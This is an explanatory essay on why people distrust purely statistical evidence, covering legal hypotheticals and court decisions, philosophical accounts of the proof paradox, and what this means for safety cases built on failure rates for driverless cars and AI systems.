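# Why people distrust purely statistical assurances, and what AI safety cases need besides failure rates

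## What counts as a purely statistical assurance?

A purely statistical assurance is a reason to think something is true or safe based only on how often that holds in some group, with no evidence specific to the case at hand. Insurers use this kind of reasoning to price policies. Courts, jurors, passengers and regulators often refuse to act on it, sometimes even when they accept that the number is correct. Legal scholars and philosophers have debated that refusal since the 1970s, mostly using hypothetical lawsuits, and psychologists have tested it on mock jurors. The issue now matters in practice to makers of driverless cars and other AI systems, who can count how often their systems fail and need to know what they can conclude from the count.

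In the standard legal example, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is colour-blind and the only witness. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest, so she sues Blue Bus. A civil claimant has to show only that her claim is more likely than not, and 80% is well above that threshold. Yet many people feel that she should not win on the percentage alone. This puzzle has been familiar to lawyers since Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971).

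Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Someone deciding whether to ride in one can treat that figure as a reason to expect a safe trip.

In both examples, somebody offers a rate for a group as the reason to accept a claim about one case. The groups are the town's buses and the miles Waymo's cars have already driven, and the cases are the bus that hit Mrs. Brown and tonight's ride. Nobody has examined that particular bus or ride, and anyone could have looked up the 80% the day before the accident.

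### Rates, groups and individualized evidence

A base rate is the share of a group that has some property, known before anyone examines the particular case. The group is called the reference class. Any one case belongs to many reference classes with different rates. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of people who exercise regularly have lung cancer, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, neither figure is enough to determine how likely a smoker who exercises is to have it. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so whether a car is "safer than a human driver" depends on which human drivers it is compared with.

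Bare statistical evidence is evidence that gives only a base rate. Legal writers also call it naked statistical evidence, and they contrast it with individualized evidence, which concerns the particular case. An eyewitness report is individualized evidence, and so is a trace the event left behind.

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) asked what makes evidence individualized, and suggested that people want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the disputed fact. In her taxi version of the puzzle, a cab causes an accident in a town where the Red Cab company operates six out of ten cabs. If a witness says that the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain why one of its cabs caused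 an accident. If a red cab also hit a parked car four blocks further on, and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness would explain both collisions. The six-in-ten figure has no such connection with the accident.

Some statistics count as individualized evidence rather than bare statistical evidence. Thomson's example is a job applicant who alleges racial discrimination and produces statistics showing that the employer's workforce looks very different from the local population. She counts these statistics as individualized because an intention to discriminate would explain both them and the rejection. Other writers doubt that the line between individualized and bare statistical evidence is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their objection that all evidence places a person in some class, and that even an eyewitness belongs to a class of witnesses with its own rate of accuracy.

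Ross (2020), in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, counts a legal case as purely statistical when statistics are the only support for even one of the claims the case needs, however much individualized evidence supports the others. Mrs. Brown can testify that a bus hit her, but her only evidence that the bus belonged to Blue Bus is a percentage, and she has no case against the company without showing whose bus it was. An engineer can be in much the same position, with many test results but only a rate to support one step in the reasoning.

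### Where a failure rate sits in a safety case

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, miles or uses. The choice of unit can change the answer. In an example from Waymo, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Using the first figure for human drivers and the second for driverless cars would make the driverless cars look twice as dangerous, even if both drove identically.

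A failure rate describes past use. It becomes a base rate when somebody uses it to judge the next trip, conversation or software release. In nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, that judgement is usually part of a larger document called a safety case, which gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) uses a very similar definition.

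*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the use of safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Previously, regulators mostly wrote rules and companies showed that they had followed them. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes how companies then became responsible for arguing that their systems were acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which proposes the method for the most capable AI models, treats a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

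Most writers divide a safety case into some form of claim, argument and evidence, the structure that the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3* recommends for military aircraft. A short invented example for a driverless taxi shows how the parts fit together. It has one claim and two lines of support, one based on a failure rate and the other on a hazard, a specific condition that can lead to harm.

| | Support from a failure rate | Support from a hazard |
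|---|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver on the city streets of Phoenix. | The same. |
| Argument | Over its past miles there the taxi injured fewer people per mile than human drivers did, and next year's software, streets and traffic will be similar enough for that to continue. | A lane closed for roadworks is a known hazard, and the taxi detects the closure and stops or changes lane before entering. |
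| Evidence | Crash reports and mileage records. | Track tests with different layouts of cones and signs, in daylight and at night. |

The failure rate comes from the bottom row. It is one count divided by another, and it bears on the claim only through the argument above it, in particular the assumption that next year will resemble last year. Kelly reviewed safety cases and found that authors often neglect this argument, supplying hundreds of pages of analysis and leaving the reader to guess how it relates to the safety objectives. The UK Ministry of Defence likewise says that a contractor who relies on records of past use should show that they apply to the updated system, which is a substantial requirement for a taxi that receives new software every few weeks.

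Rates can appear in the claim too, as targets. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which an AI system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more, and they note that a common target for driverless cars is to be at least as safe as a human driver. Setting a target provides no evidence that the system meets it. Developers can also measure rates after release to check what the safety case predicted. If a developer estimated what share of harmful requests a safeguard would stop, Buhl and colleagues want it to keep measuring the share actually stopped. Waymo uses its own crash statistics this way. It calls them "retrospective validation" and relies on a safety case, completed beforehand, to support the claim that a software release is safe enough.

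The car also differs from the bus because a court decides what happened, whereas a safety case is a prediction. The bus that hit Mrs. Brown was already either a Blue Bus or a Red Bus when she sued, and a witness or a scrape of paint might still have turned up to show which. Next year's crashes have no witnesses or traces yet, so any evidence about them has to come from past performance or from things that would cause or prevent them, such as how the car handles a closed lane.

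### Three complaints about a number

People who say they distrust a statistical assurance may mean that the number is wrong, that it is right but not enough, or that it measures the wrong thing. A developer who mistakes one complaint for another will offer the wrong remedy.

Statistics are wrong often enough to justify some suspicion. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, the paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of one such death from natural causes in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared that figure to get 1 in 73 million for two. This is valid only if the deaths were independent, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, genes or surroundings may predispose a whole family to such deaths. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

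Crash statistics are also open to a more ordinary error, which is comparing counts that include different kinds of crashes. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed 736 public-road crashes that companies had reported for self-driving cars. They judged that only 22% were serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have reported them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would have made self-driving cars look far worse than they were. Better counting can correct this error, at least in principle.

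Someone can accept that a statistic is correct and still think it is not enough. Gardiner illustrates this with two cases in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*. In the first, the only evidence that a red taxi hit the victim is that the Red Taxi company runs 75% of the taxis in town. In the second, two companies run half the taxis each, and the victim says that the taxi was red; tests show that she identifies the colour correctly 70% of the time in such conditions. The first case gives the higher probability, but the second seems the better basis for a verdict, and Gardiner expects courts to treat it that way. Mock jurors also respond differently to the two kinds of evidence, as Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé reported in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999). Similarly, a passenger can accept every figure that a driverless car company publishes and still want to know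 what the car does when it meets a closed lane.

A correct number can also measure the wrong thing. Even an accurate figure in Clark's trial would have shown the jury only how rare it is for two infants in one family to die naturally. The jury had to decide whether murder was the likelier explanation for deaths that had already occurred, and it is also very rare for a mother to kill two infants.

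Negligence claims face a related problem. Suppose an employer's carelessness raises the rate of an illness among its workers from 10 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. Good data could show that increase beyond serious doubt. But ten of every fifteen sick workers would have fallen ill anyway, so without further evidence, any given worker's illness probably had another cause. *Causation in Tort* notes that in American law, proof that negligence significantly raised a risk does not establish that it caused the particular injury.

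For AI systems, it is often hard to decide what to count. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) recommends statistical evidence where people can fully specify the outcomes and can accept some bad ones in order to measure them. It describes such evidence as a poor fit where nobody can fully specify the objective in advance. A harmful chatbot answer is much harder to define than a road injury, and a published rate covers only the harms that somebody thought to include.

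Even with an agreed definition, a rate per conversation and a daily total answer different questions. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's conversations contains one harmful answer, and that people hold 5 million conversations with it a day:

5,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 500 harmful answers a day

That is about one every three minutes. A person with a single question will naturally look at the rate, while a health official who wants to know how many people may need help will care more about the 500. If use doubles and the rate stays the same, the total rises to 1,000 a day, and the company can truthfully report that its model has become no less safe. Totals can also mislead, because a growing fleet can have more crashes each year while its crash rate falls. This is why Waymo asks readers to look at crashes per mile.

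Neither figure shows who receives the harmful answers. If they were spread randomly across conversations, someone who had ten conversations a day would have about a 31% chance of getting at least one in a year. But they may well be concentrated in certain kinds of conversation. If all 500 came from the 1% of conversations about medicine doses, the rate in those conversations would be 1 in 100, and a patient who relied on the published rate of 1 in 10,000 would be using the wrong reference class.

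## Do courts refuse to decide cases on statistics alone?

Legal writers have often said that courts refuse to decide cases on statistics alone, and they usually cite *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 decision by the highest court of Massachusetts. According to a summary for law students, StudyBuddy Pro's *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, a woman was driving along Main Street when an oncoming bus forced her to the right and she hit a parked car. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a licence to run a bus line on that street. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, ruling that there was too little evidence for a jury to consider, and the appeal judges agreed. They accepted that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the claim that the bus was Rapid Transit's, but said this was not enough.

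Tribe pointed out that nobody in *Smith* produced a percentage. He added the 80% himself in 1971, when he turned the case into the Blue Bus hypothetical. This is a large change because readers of the hypothetical have to accept the 80%, while the real judges could doubt that a licence for one route proved very much, since somebody else's bus could have used the street.

Tribe thought such a figure could be meaningful in a single case. Someone who knows only that the defendant runs 80% of the blue buses should be as willing to bet that the bus was the defendant's as to bet on drawing a card marked "True" from a deck where 80 of the 100 cards are marked that way. His objection was about what jurors should think by the end of a trial, when the plaintiff has had time to look for other evidence. If she still offers only a market share, jurors may suspect that she found something unhelpful or never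 looked. Tribe thought they could rationally put the probability that the bus was the defendant's below 50%, even if the company ran 99% of the blue buses. He allowed that the statistic might be enough if she could explain why she had no other evidence.

He also worried that if market share were enough to win a case, plaintiffs would have no reason to investigate further, and a company with four-fifths of the buses would pay for all the unexplained accidents, however carefully its drivers drove.

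### The gatecrasher and the prison yard

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a second hypothetical in 1977. *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (Nunn, 2015) quotes it in full. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is therefore 50.1%. If that is enough to win a civil case, the organisers can sue all 1,000 spectators in turn and collect 1,000 admission fees, although they lost only 501.

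One reply, from the legal scholar David Kaye, is that 50.1% is too high once we account for the missing evidence. Suppose the organisers would have had further evidence, such as a photograph, against 5% of the real gatecrashers and none of the people who paid. The spectators with no such evidence against them would then include about 476 gatecrashers and 499 payers. The probability that any one of them is a gatecrasher falls to about 49%, so the organisers lose.

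Other writers have proposed changing the rules. Glanville Williams, a Welsh legal scholar, wanted plaintiffs to tie their evidence to the particular defendant or accept reduced damages. Krauss discusses a similar scheme in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*. If admission was $1, charging every spectator 50.1 cents would recover the $501 the organisers lost, but the 499 people who had paid would be charged again. Sir Richard Eggleston, however, thought the organisers should simply win, because denying a remedy to the side with the better odds would be a greater injustice.

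Nunn rests his answer on the constitutional right to a fair trial. If 502 spectators lose their cases, at least one of them must have paid for admission. The evidence against all 502 is identical, so he argues that no court should hold any of them liable on it. This is a proposal rather than settled law. Federal appeals courts have disagreed even about whether prosecutors may use incompatible accounts of one crime to convict different people.

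The probability is much higher in the prison yard case, which the law professor Charles Nesson published in 1979. A distant witness sees 24 of 25 identically dressed prisoners kill a guard while the other one hides in a shed. He then rejoins the group, and nobody can tell which prisoner he was. Each prisoner is therefore 96% likely to be guilty. Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, notes that a society which regretted a wrongful conviction 19 times as much as a wrongful acquittal would convict at 95% certainty (19/20). On that standard, a jury should convict any prisoner the state chose to try. Many people would still be reluctant to convict, but less so if the 96% probability came from an eyewitness. Shaviro calls the refusal to accept purely statistical evidence the "Smith rule" and attributes it to squeamishness about visible error.

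### Decisions on both sides

No court has had to decide the rodeo or prison yard case, but judges have faced some that resemble the Blue Bus. In *Guenther v. Armstrong Rubber* (1969), an exploding tyre injured a mechanic, and the evidence suggested that Armstrong had made 75% to 80% of the tyres that could have been the one that exploded. Judge McLaughlin, writing for a federal appeals court, refused to let the case go to a jury on that percentage alone and said that any verdict based on it would be a guess. The mechanic still got a new trial, because he had also identified a particular tyre as the one that injured him, and a jury had to decide whether to believe him.

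Ten years later, a Michigan appeals court reached the opposite result in *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp* (1979). A sheet of ice came off a passing yellow truck with a Hertz logo and smashed a car's windscreen, and Joyce Kaminsky lost her right eye. Hertz owned about 90% of the trucks that carried its logo, and franchisees and licensees owned the rest. The trial judge ruled for Hertz without a trial, and the appeals court reversed. The witnesses' report of the logo was individualized evidence, but inferring from it that Hertz owned the truck depended on a base rate. Hertz could also find out where its trucks had been much more easily than the Kaminskys could. In both *Guenther* and *Kaminsky*, the judges decided only whether the plaintiff had enough evidence to continue, not who was liable.

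The US Supreme Court has accepted an inference from a base rate even in a criminal case. Tribe explains that at the time of *Turner v. United States* (1970), it was a crime to conceal heroin knowing that it had been imported illegally, and about 98% of the heroin in the country had been. The court held that a jury could infer illegal importation from possession of heroin unless the defendant gave a satisfactory explanation, so the prosecution did not have to trace the particular packet.

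Writers who believe that courts resist statistics often cite the long dispute over the sentencing of Charles Shonubi. In 1991, customs officers at a New York airport caught him with 427.4 grams of heroin in balloons that he had swallowed. There was evidence of seven earlier smuggling trips, but nobody had recovered any drugs from them. Federal sentences depended on the total quantity, so the judge assumed that every trip had been alike:

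8 × 427.4 grams = 3,419.2 grams

The appeals court rejected this in 1993. The trial judge then estimated the earlier loads from data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. The appeals court rejected that too, in 1997, because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi. The second method used better data than the first, but the judge still had to choose a reference class, and Shonubi's nationality and airport may have been poor guides to how much he carried.

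In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made it to the same formula, and decades later Sindell could not show whose pills her mother had bought. The California Supreme Court allowed her to recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, except from any that could prove they had not made the pills. A company with 20% of the market would pay 20% of the damages. Under such a rule, Blue Bus would pay for 80% of the unexplained accidents instead of all of them, which largely answers Tribe's complaint about unfairness. But the court did not find that any one company's pills had harmed Sindell. The case shows that judges will sometimes use statistics to divide damages, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept statistics as proof of what happened.

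### Is there a general aversion?

Allen and Smiciklas (2022) argue in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes* that American law has no general aversion to statistical proof, even when a base rate is the only evidence. They say courts test whether evidence is reliable, and require a party who offers a probability to show how someone arrived at it and how it applies to the case. They searched for decisions using the phrase "mere probability is insufficient" and found that the judges had rejected poor evidence, and that none had treated probability as defective in itself.

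*People v. Collins* (1968) fits this account well. Witnesses to a robbery in California had described a blonde white woman with a ponytail and a black man with a beard and moustache, who left in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor had a matching couple on trial, and asked a mathematics instructor to assume a frequency for each of six characteristics and multiply them:

1/10 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/12,000,000

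In *People v. Collins*, the prosecutor multiplied six frequencies to get 1 in 12 million and told the jury that this was the chance that the couple were innocent. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction. There was no evidence for any of the six frequencies, and they were not independent, since many bearded men also have moustaches. The witnesses might also have been mistaken about what they saw. Even a correct result would not have been the probability of innocence. Among 24 million couples, one would expect about two to match, and a couple chosen at random from those two would have an even chance of being innocent. The judges added that they saw no inherent conflict between mathematics and law. Allen and Smiciklas found that courts in other states had cited *Collins* 79 times, almost always on the need for reliable data and careful presentation.

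Courts sometimes rely on rates that came from outside the event in dispute. To convict someone of mail fraud, American prosecutors have to prove that a document went through the post. They often do so by showing that an office normally mailed such documents. In *United States v. Kelley* (1991), the appeals court upheld the conviction even though a witness conceded that the office might not have followed its practice every time.

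Another example is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), about whether the drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The appeals judges said that studies could prove causation on the balance of probabilities only if they showed that the drug more than doubled the risk. On simple assumptions, if exposure multiplies a risk by R, it causes (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people. That share is 1/2 if the risk doubles and 2/3 if it triples, so it exceeds one half only when the risk more than doubles. Setting this threshold suggests that the judges had no general objection to statistics.

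Allen and Smiciklas regard *Smith* as a minor case that later courts moved away from. In *Commonwealth v. Gomes* (1988), the same Massachusetts court attributed past reluctance about statistics to speculative figures and misleading presentation, and said it admitted statistics based on accepted scientific principles. In *Commonwealth v. Joyner* (2014), it described fingerprint identification as "necessarily probabilistic" and held that fingerprint evidence was sufficient to convict. Allen and Smiciklas also say that *Shonubi* depended on the wording of the federal sentencing guidelines, and that the appeals court that decided it later dismissed its own demand for specific evidence as a passing remark. By 2008 that court was allowing judges to use the market price to convert seized drug money into a quantity of drugs.

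This evidence is strong against a general ban, but some signs of reluctance remain. *Joyner* was about a fingerprint left at the scene, so it does not establish that a Massachusetts court would now accept a bus company's market share. The judges in *Guenther* objected to deciding on a percentage, not to how anyone had measured it. Legal scholars David Enoch and Talia Fisher concluded in 2015 that courts still generally prefer individualized evidence. Allen and Smiciklas reply that the scholars who say this do not cite decisions from this century that reject statistics as a category.

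The contrary reading has more support outside the United States. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about a woman who died of an asbestos-related cancer, Lord Rodger said that statistics do not deal with the individual case and that a court needs something more to decide what happened in it. His example of such additional evidence was a patient becoming ill immediately after taking a drug already associated with that illness. His remark was not necessary to the decision, because English law has a special causation rule for that cancer. Other judges in the case were more open to statistical proof. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar position on DNA in 1992, when it described a match as a statistical statement that did not relieve trial judges of weighing all the other evidence. It has since accepted that a sufficiently rare profile can establish whose DNA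 it is.

Krauss's view falls between these two readings. He accepts that courts might well reject the Blue Bus claim, but finds many areas in which they let statistics decide a case, especially when individualized evidence would be impossible to get. In litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam, a federal judge warned that requiring individualized evidence could let companies escape liability for injuries to thousands of people. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let meat-processing workers use average times to show how long they spent putting on protective gear, when their employer had not recorded the actual times.

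### Why DNA matches are accepted

Courts in several American states have upheld convictions in which DNA was the only evidence identifying the culprit. According to Allen and Smiciklas, the Irish Supreme Court also upheld such a conviction in *Wilson v. DPP* (2017). Some defendants found through a database search have argued that a match only places them in a class of possible suspects. Krauss reports that the legal scholar Andrea Roth found that American appeals courts have uniformly rejected this argument.

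Roth's explanation is that some matches give probabilities so high that courts treat them as certainties. A match means little without an estimate of how many other people would also match. Suppose that 10 million people could have left a bloodstain and one person in a million has the profile found in it. About ten people would match by coincidence, in addition to the person who left the blood, so with no other evidence, the probability that the person who matched left the blood would be about 1 in 11. If the profile occurs in one person in a trillion, the expected number of coincidental matches falls to 0.00001, and the blood almost certainly came from the person who matched, leaving aside close relatives and laboratory mistakes.

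But the size of the probability cannot fully explain people's reactions. If the prison yard held a million prisoners and only one was innocent, each would have a 99.9999% probability of being guilty, and Krauss takes the example to show that many people would still object to convicting one at random. A bloodstain differs because the crime produced it. Enoch and Fisher argue that a jury can reason from a DNA match to its best explanation, namely that the defendant left the DNA, whereas we don't need any one prisoner's guilt to explain how many prisoners were in the yard.

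Allen and Smiciklas reject this distinction as a guide to the law. They argue that a bloodstain does not by itself show whose blood it is, and that linking it to the defendant depends on how common the profile is in the population, which is a base rate. They find no sign that American evidence law treats traces as a separate category, and the heroin and mail fraud cases support them. Still, the population figure is relevant to the crime only because of where the blood came from. The rarity of the profile then determines how many other people could have left the blood.

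Even an overwhelming match may not prove what the prosecution needs to prove. In *State v. Pastuer* (2010), investigators found a drop of a murdered woman's blood on her former partner's shoe. The match showed that the blood was hers, but the two had lived together for a long time and nobody could show how or when it got there. The North Carolina appeals court found the evidence insufficient to convict him.

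Courts sometimes examine the source of a DNA figure less closely than Allen and Smiciklas's account might suggest. In *People v. Chubbs*, a California murder case, one laboratory estimated that about one black person in 10,000 would have the relevant profile. A computer program later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated black person. The defence asked for the program's source code, but in 2015 an appeals court overturned an order to disclose it, partly to protect the developer's trade secrets. The ruling came before trial, so it did not decide whether the DNA was enough to convict.

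### How Mrs. Brown might fare

The decisions do not support an outright ban on proof by statistics. Judges repeatedly ask where the number came from and whether it fits the case. The prosecutor in *Collins* could not say where the numbers came from, and the statistic about the blood on the shoe in *Pastuer* did not fit the case. Judges are also more willing to rely on a rate when the other side holds the better evidence or when no better evidence exists.

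If Mrs. Brown sued Blue Bus in an American court today, a judge would probably ask whether the 80% was a share of the buses in the depots or of the buses on her street at that hour. The judge might also ask whether charter buses used the street, and whether she had requested the company's timetables and repair records. If she had good answers, she might get as far as the Kaminskys did, but a judge who followed *Guenther* could still stop the case before it reached a jury.

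## What might a bare statistic lack that other evidence has?

Judges often have ordinary reasons to doubt a statistic, such as that the figure is unsupported or the reference class is badly chosen. Philosophers have tried to set those reasons aside by inventing cases in which nobody disputes the figure, then asking whether the evidence still lacks anything. Many use a larger version of the prison yard. One hundred prisoners are exercising when 99 of them attack a guard. The other takes no part, and nobody can tell which one he was. The state charges one of the hundred, Jones.

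The probability that Jones is guilty is 99%, yet most people who have written about the case think a court should not convict him. Many would accept a conviction if a witness testified to seeing Jones hit the guard, even if the witness was less than 99% reliable. The proof paradox is that bare statistics seem unable to support a verdict that weaker individualized evidence would support.

Anyone who wants to defend this reaction has to find a real difference between the 99% figure and the witness, and explain why a court should care about that difference when the figure is more likely to be right.

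### A causal link to the disputed fact

Thomson thought that a bare statistic lacks an appropriate causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. When a reliable witness reports that Jones hit the guard, his doing so caused the report, but the figure of 99 in 100 has no such connection to Jones in particular. She thought that a jury relying on the figure would be right only by luck. In a passage that Krauss quotes, she wrote that a person's reason for believing something must "ensure, or guarantee" that it is true.

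Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, repeats several philosophers' objection to Thomson that Jones's conduct did affect the figure. If he joined the attack, there were 99 attackers, and if he had stayed out there would have been 98. His guilt is therefore one of the causes of the evidence against him. A defender of Thomson could reply that this is the wrong sort of connection, because Jones raised the total but the total doesn't implicate him any more than the man beside him. That seems correct, but it depends on what counts as an "appropriate" connection, and Thomson admitted that her requirement was hard to explain.

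Enoch and Fisher (2013) raise a different problem in *Statistical Evidence*. If all 100 prisoners had attacked the guard, the evidence would still be a figure about a group, but nobody would hesitate to convict Jones. Thomson made an exception for certainty, which Enoch and Fisher consider ad hoc. They also point out that courts sometimes hear expert evidence about mathematics, even though mathematical truths do not cause anything.

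Krauss argues that even if Thomson's causal account identifies the right difference, she never explains why that difference matters in court. Thomson may have found something that a person needs in order to *know* that Jones is guilty, but it does not follow that a jury needs it to convict him.

### Whether the conclusion would have changed

Enoch, Fisher and the philosopher Levi Spectre proposed in 2012 that bare statistics lack sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false.

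Enoch and Fisher introduce the idea with two lottery tickets, here called Ann's and Ben's. Ann's had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place, but she has not seen the result. Ben's had a better chance, perhaps one in a thousand, but he has read in the newspaper that a different number won. Newspapers occasionally misprint results, so suppose the chance that Ben won after all is also one in a million. Most people would say that Ben knows he lost and that Ann does not. If Ann's ticket had won, she would still believe it had lost, because the odds would look the same to her. If Ben's had won, the newspaper would almost certainly have printed his number, and he would have believed he had won.

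Suppose Jones was the one prisoner in the yard who stayed out of the attack. The court would have the same figure and would still convict him. If his staying out instead reduced the number of attackers to 98, a court that convicts at 99% would probably still convict him. Sensitivity therefore avoids the objection about Jones's effect on the total, because the small change in the evidence doesn't change the verdict. A verdict based on a good witness's testimony is different, because she would probably not have named Jones if he had done nothing.

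Ross describes a problem with requiring verdicts to be sensitive. No false verdict can be sensitive, since the court reached it even though it was false. But if several honest and convincing witnesses all identify the wrong man, many people would say that the court made a reasonable decision on the evidence it had. The same problem arises if the only witness to a bus accident is colour-blind and nobody, including her, knows it.

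Enoch and Fisher accept that individualized evidence can fail the sensitivity test. They note that lawyers often discredit witnesses by showing that they would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. But they argue that even good statistical evidence fails the test. This is a fair defence of the contrast between a witness and a base rate, but it means that sensitivity works better for judging types of evidence than for deciding whether a court was entitled to a particular verdict.

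### Whether a mistake would need explaining

The philosopher Martin Smith argues that bare statistics lack what he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if it would be "less normal, in the sense of requiring more explanation", for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. This account allows for reasonable mistakes, because evidence can normically support a claim that turns out to be false.

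Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, compares an optical illusion with a lottery win. If a table that looks red turned out to be white, we would expect an explanation such as red lighting or tinted glasses, and would not be satisfied to hear that tables sometimes look red. A lottery win is much less likely than an optical illusion, but it needs no special explanation, because one of the numbers simply comes up.

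If Jones turned out to be innocent, there would be nothing to explain either, since one of the hundred prisoners was innocent and it happened to be him. But if a witness had said she saw him hit the guard, we would want to know why she was wrong. She might have had a poor view or a grudge. So her report normically supports his guilt and the 99% figure does not, even though either could mislead a court.

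Smith's account may be too strict. According to Ross, it implies that a DNA match on its own lacks normic support, because coincidental matches sometimes occur and need no special explanation. This would put the account at odds with courts that have upheld convictions on DNA alone. The philosopher Marcello Di Bello has suggested that the same reasoning might also exclude fingerprints.

Michael Blome-Tillmann, another philosopher, has argued that the account is also too lenient. In his example, 1,000 people attend a bullfight but only 300 have paid. Opponents of bullfighting claim responsibility for the gatecrashing. The organisers sue Luis, a 22-year-old political science student who was in the crowd. Surveys show that 86% of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of those who studied social sciences or humanities. If Luis had paid, we might wonder why someone like him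 would buy a ticket. Statistics alone therefore seem to give normic support to the claim that he did not pay, but it would still be wrong to hold him liable.

One could reply that Luis's reasons for going might be hard to discover but not abnormal. For example, a friend might have invited him. Silva therefore gives a harder case, in which Luis belongs to a family that has protested at almost every bullfight for 15 years. The security staff recognize the family and nearly always turn them away, but the family then nearly always finds a way in without paying. Luis himself has never been seen at a bullfight before. If he did buy a ticket, somebody would need to explain how he got past security, but Silva still thinks it would be unjust to hold him liable for what his relatives usually do.

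Silva's revision requires normic support that comes from knowing about a "goal-directed disposition", a tendency that a person or thing has as part of working properly. Hearts tend to pump blood, for example, and people tend to do what they have decided to do. Silva's mother nearly always means to lock her car, and does, so he can conclude that she locked it today. His evidence is a long record of her own choices, whereas the family's record shows only that Luis may have come to share their views. A witness's testimony meets this requirement because people have a general ability to see and report what happens in front of them.

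Under the revised test, the 99% figure still fails, because it is not evidence of what Jones himself tends to do. A record of attacking guards might pass, although perhaps not if he was due for release and had a strong reason to behave. It is awkward that the record might pass, because American courts generally exclude evidence of a defendant's character when the prosecution offers it to show that he acted in character. Silva replies that the test applies only to evidence that a court has already admitted. That is consistent, but then some other principle is needed to justify excluding the record.

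### Incentives

Enoch and Fisher concede that none of these properties gives a court enough reason to reject accurate evidence. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children. Courts in the first convict only on evidence that is sensitive or has normic support, while courts in the second make fewer mistakes. Enoch and Fisher argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. In the published version of the article, *Sense and “Sensitivity”* (2015), they conclude that sensitivity explains the suspicion of statistics but doesn't justify it.

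Their justification is that courts should give people a reason to obey the law. They adapt it from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who used it to explain why courts restrict character evidence. A man's criminal record is already fixed when he decides whether to commit another crime. If the record will count heavily against him whatever he does, he has less to lose by offending.

The argument can be put as a subtraction. What deters someone is how much more likely he is to be punished if he offends:

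deterrent effect = P(punished | offends) − P(punished | does not offend)

Multiplying this by the size of the penalty gives the extra punishment that he can expect if he offends. Suppose that courts convict everyone who was in the yard, and compare this with a rule that relies on a witness who identifies 90% of attackers and wrongly names 5% of bystanders:

- Group membership alone: 1 − 1 = 0
- The witness: 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85

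With a ten-year sentence, joining the attack adds an expected eight and a half years under the second rule and nothing under the first. Jones has little influence on the outcome under the first rule, because his own choice barely changes the total. The same problem arises if the statistics favour him. If hardly anyone in the yard attacked the guard and courts treated that as proof of innocence, he could join in and expect to be acquitted.

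This also explains why sensitivity seems important. Before the attack, Jones wants it to be true that "if I stay out, they won't convict me". After the attack, the matching statement is "if I had stayed out, they wouldn't have convicted me", which is what sensitivity requires.

However, rejecting statistics improves deterrence only when other evidence has a reasonable chance of turning up. If the 99% is the only evidence, a court that rejects it will acquit everybody, and deterrence will be no better because the guilty and the innocent will still face the same chance of punishment. Ross adds that DNA cases do not usually create the problem, since whether people face a DNA match depends on how they behave. Innocent people may also be able to protect themselves. A shopper who buys a television on the day that looters steal 99 others can get proof of purchase, and a bus company can fit its buses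 with GPS.

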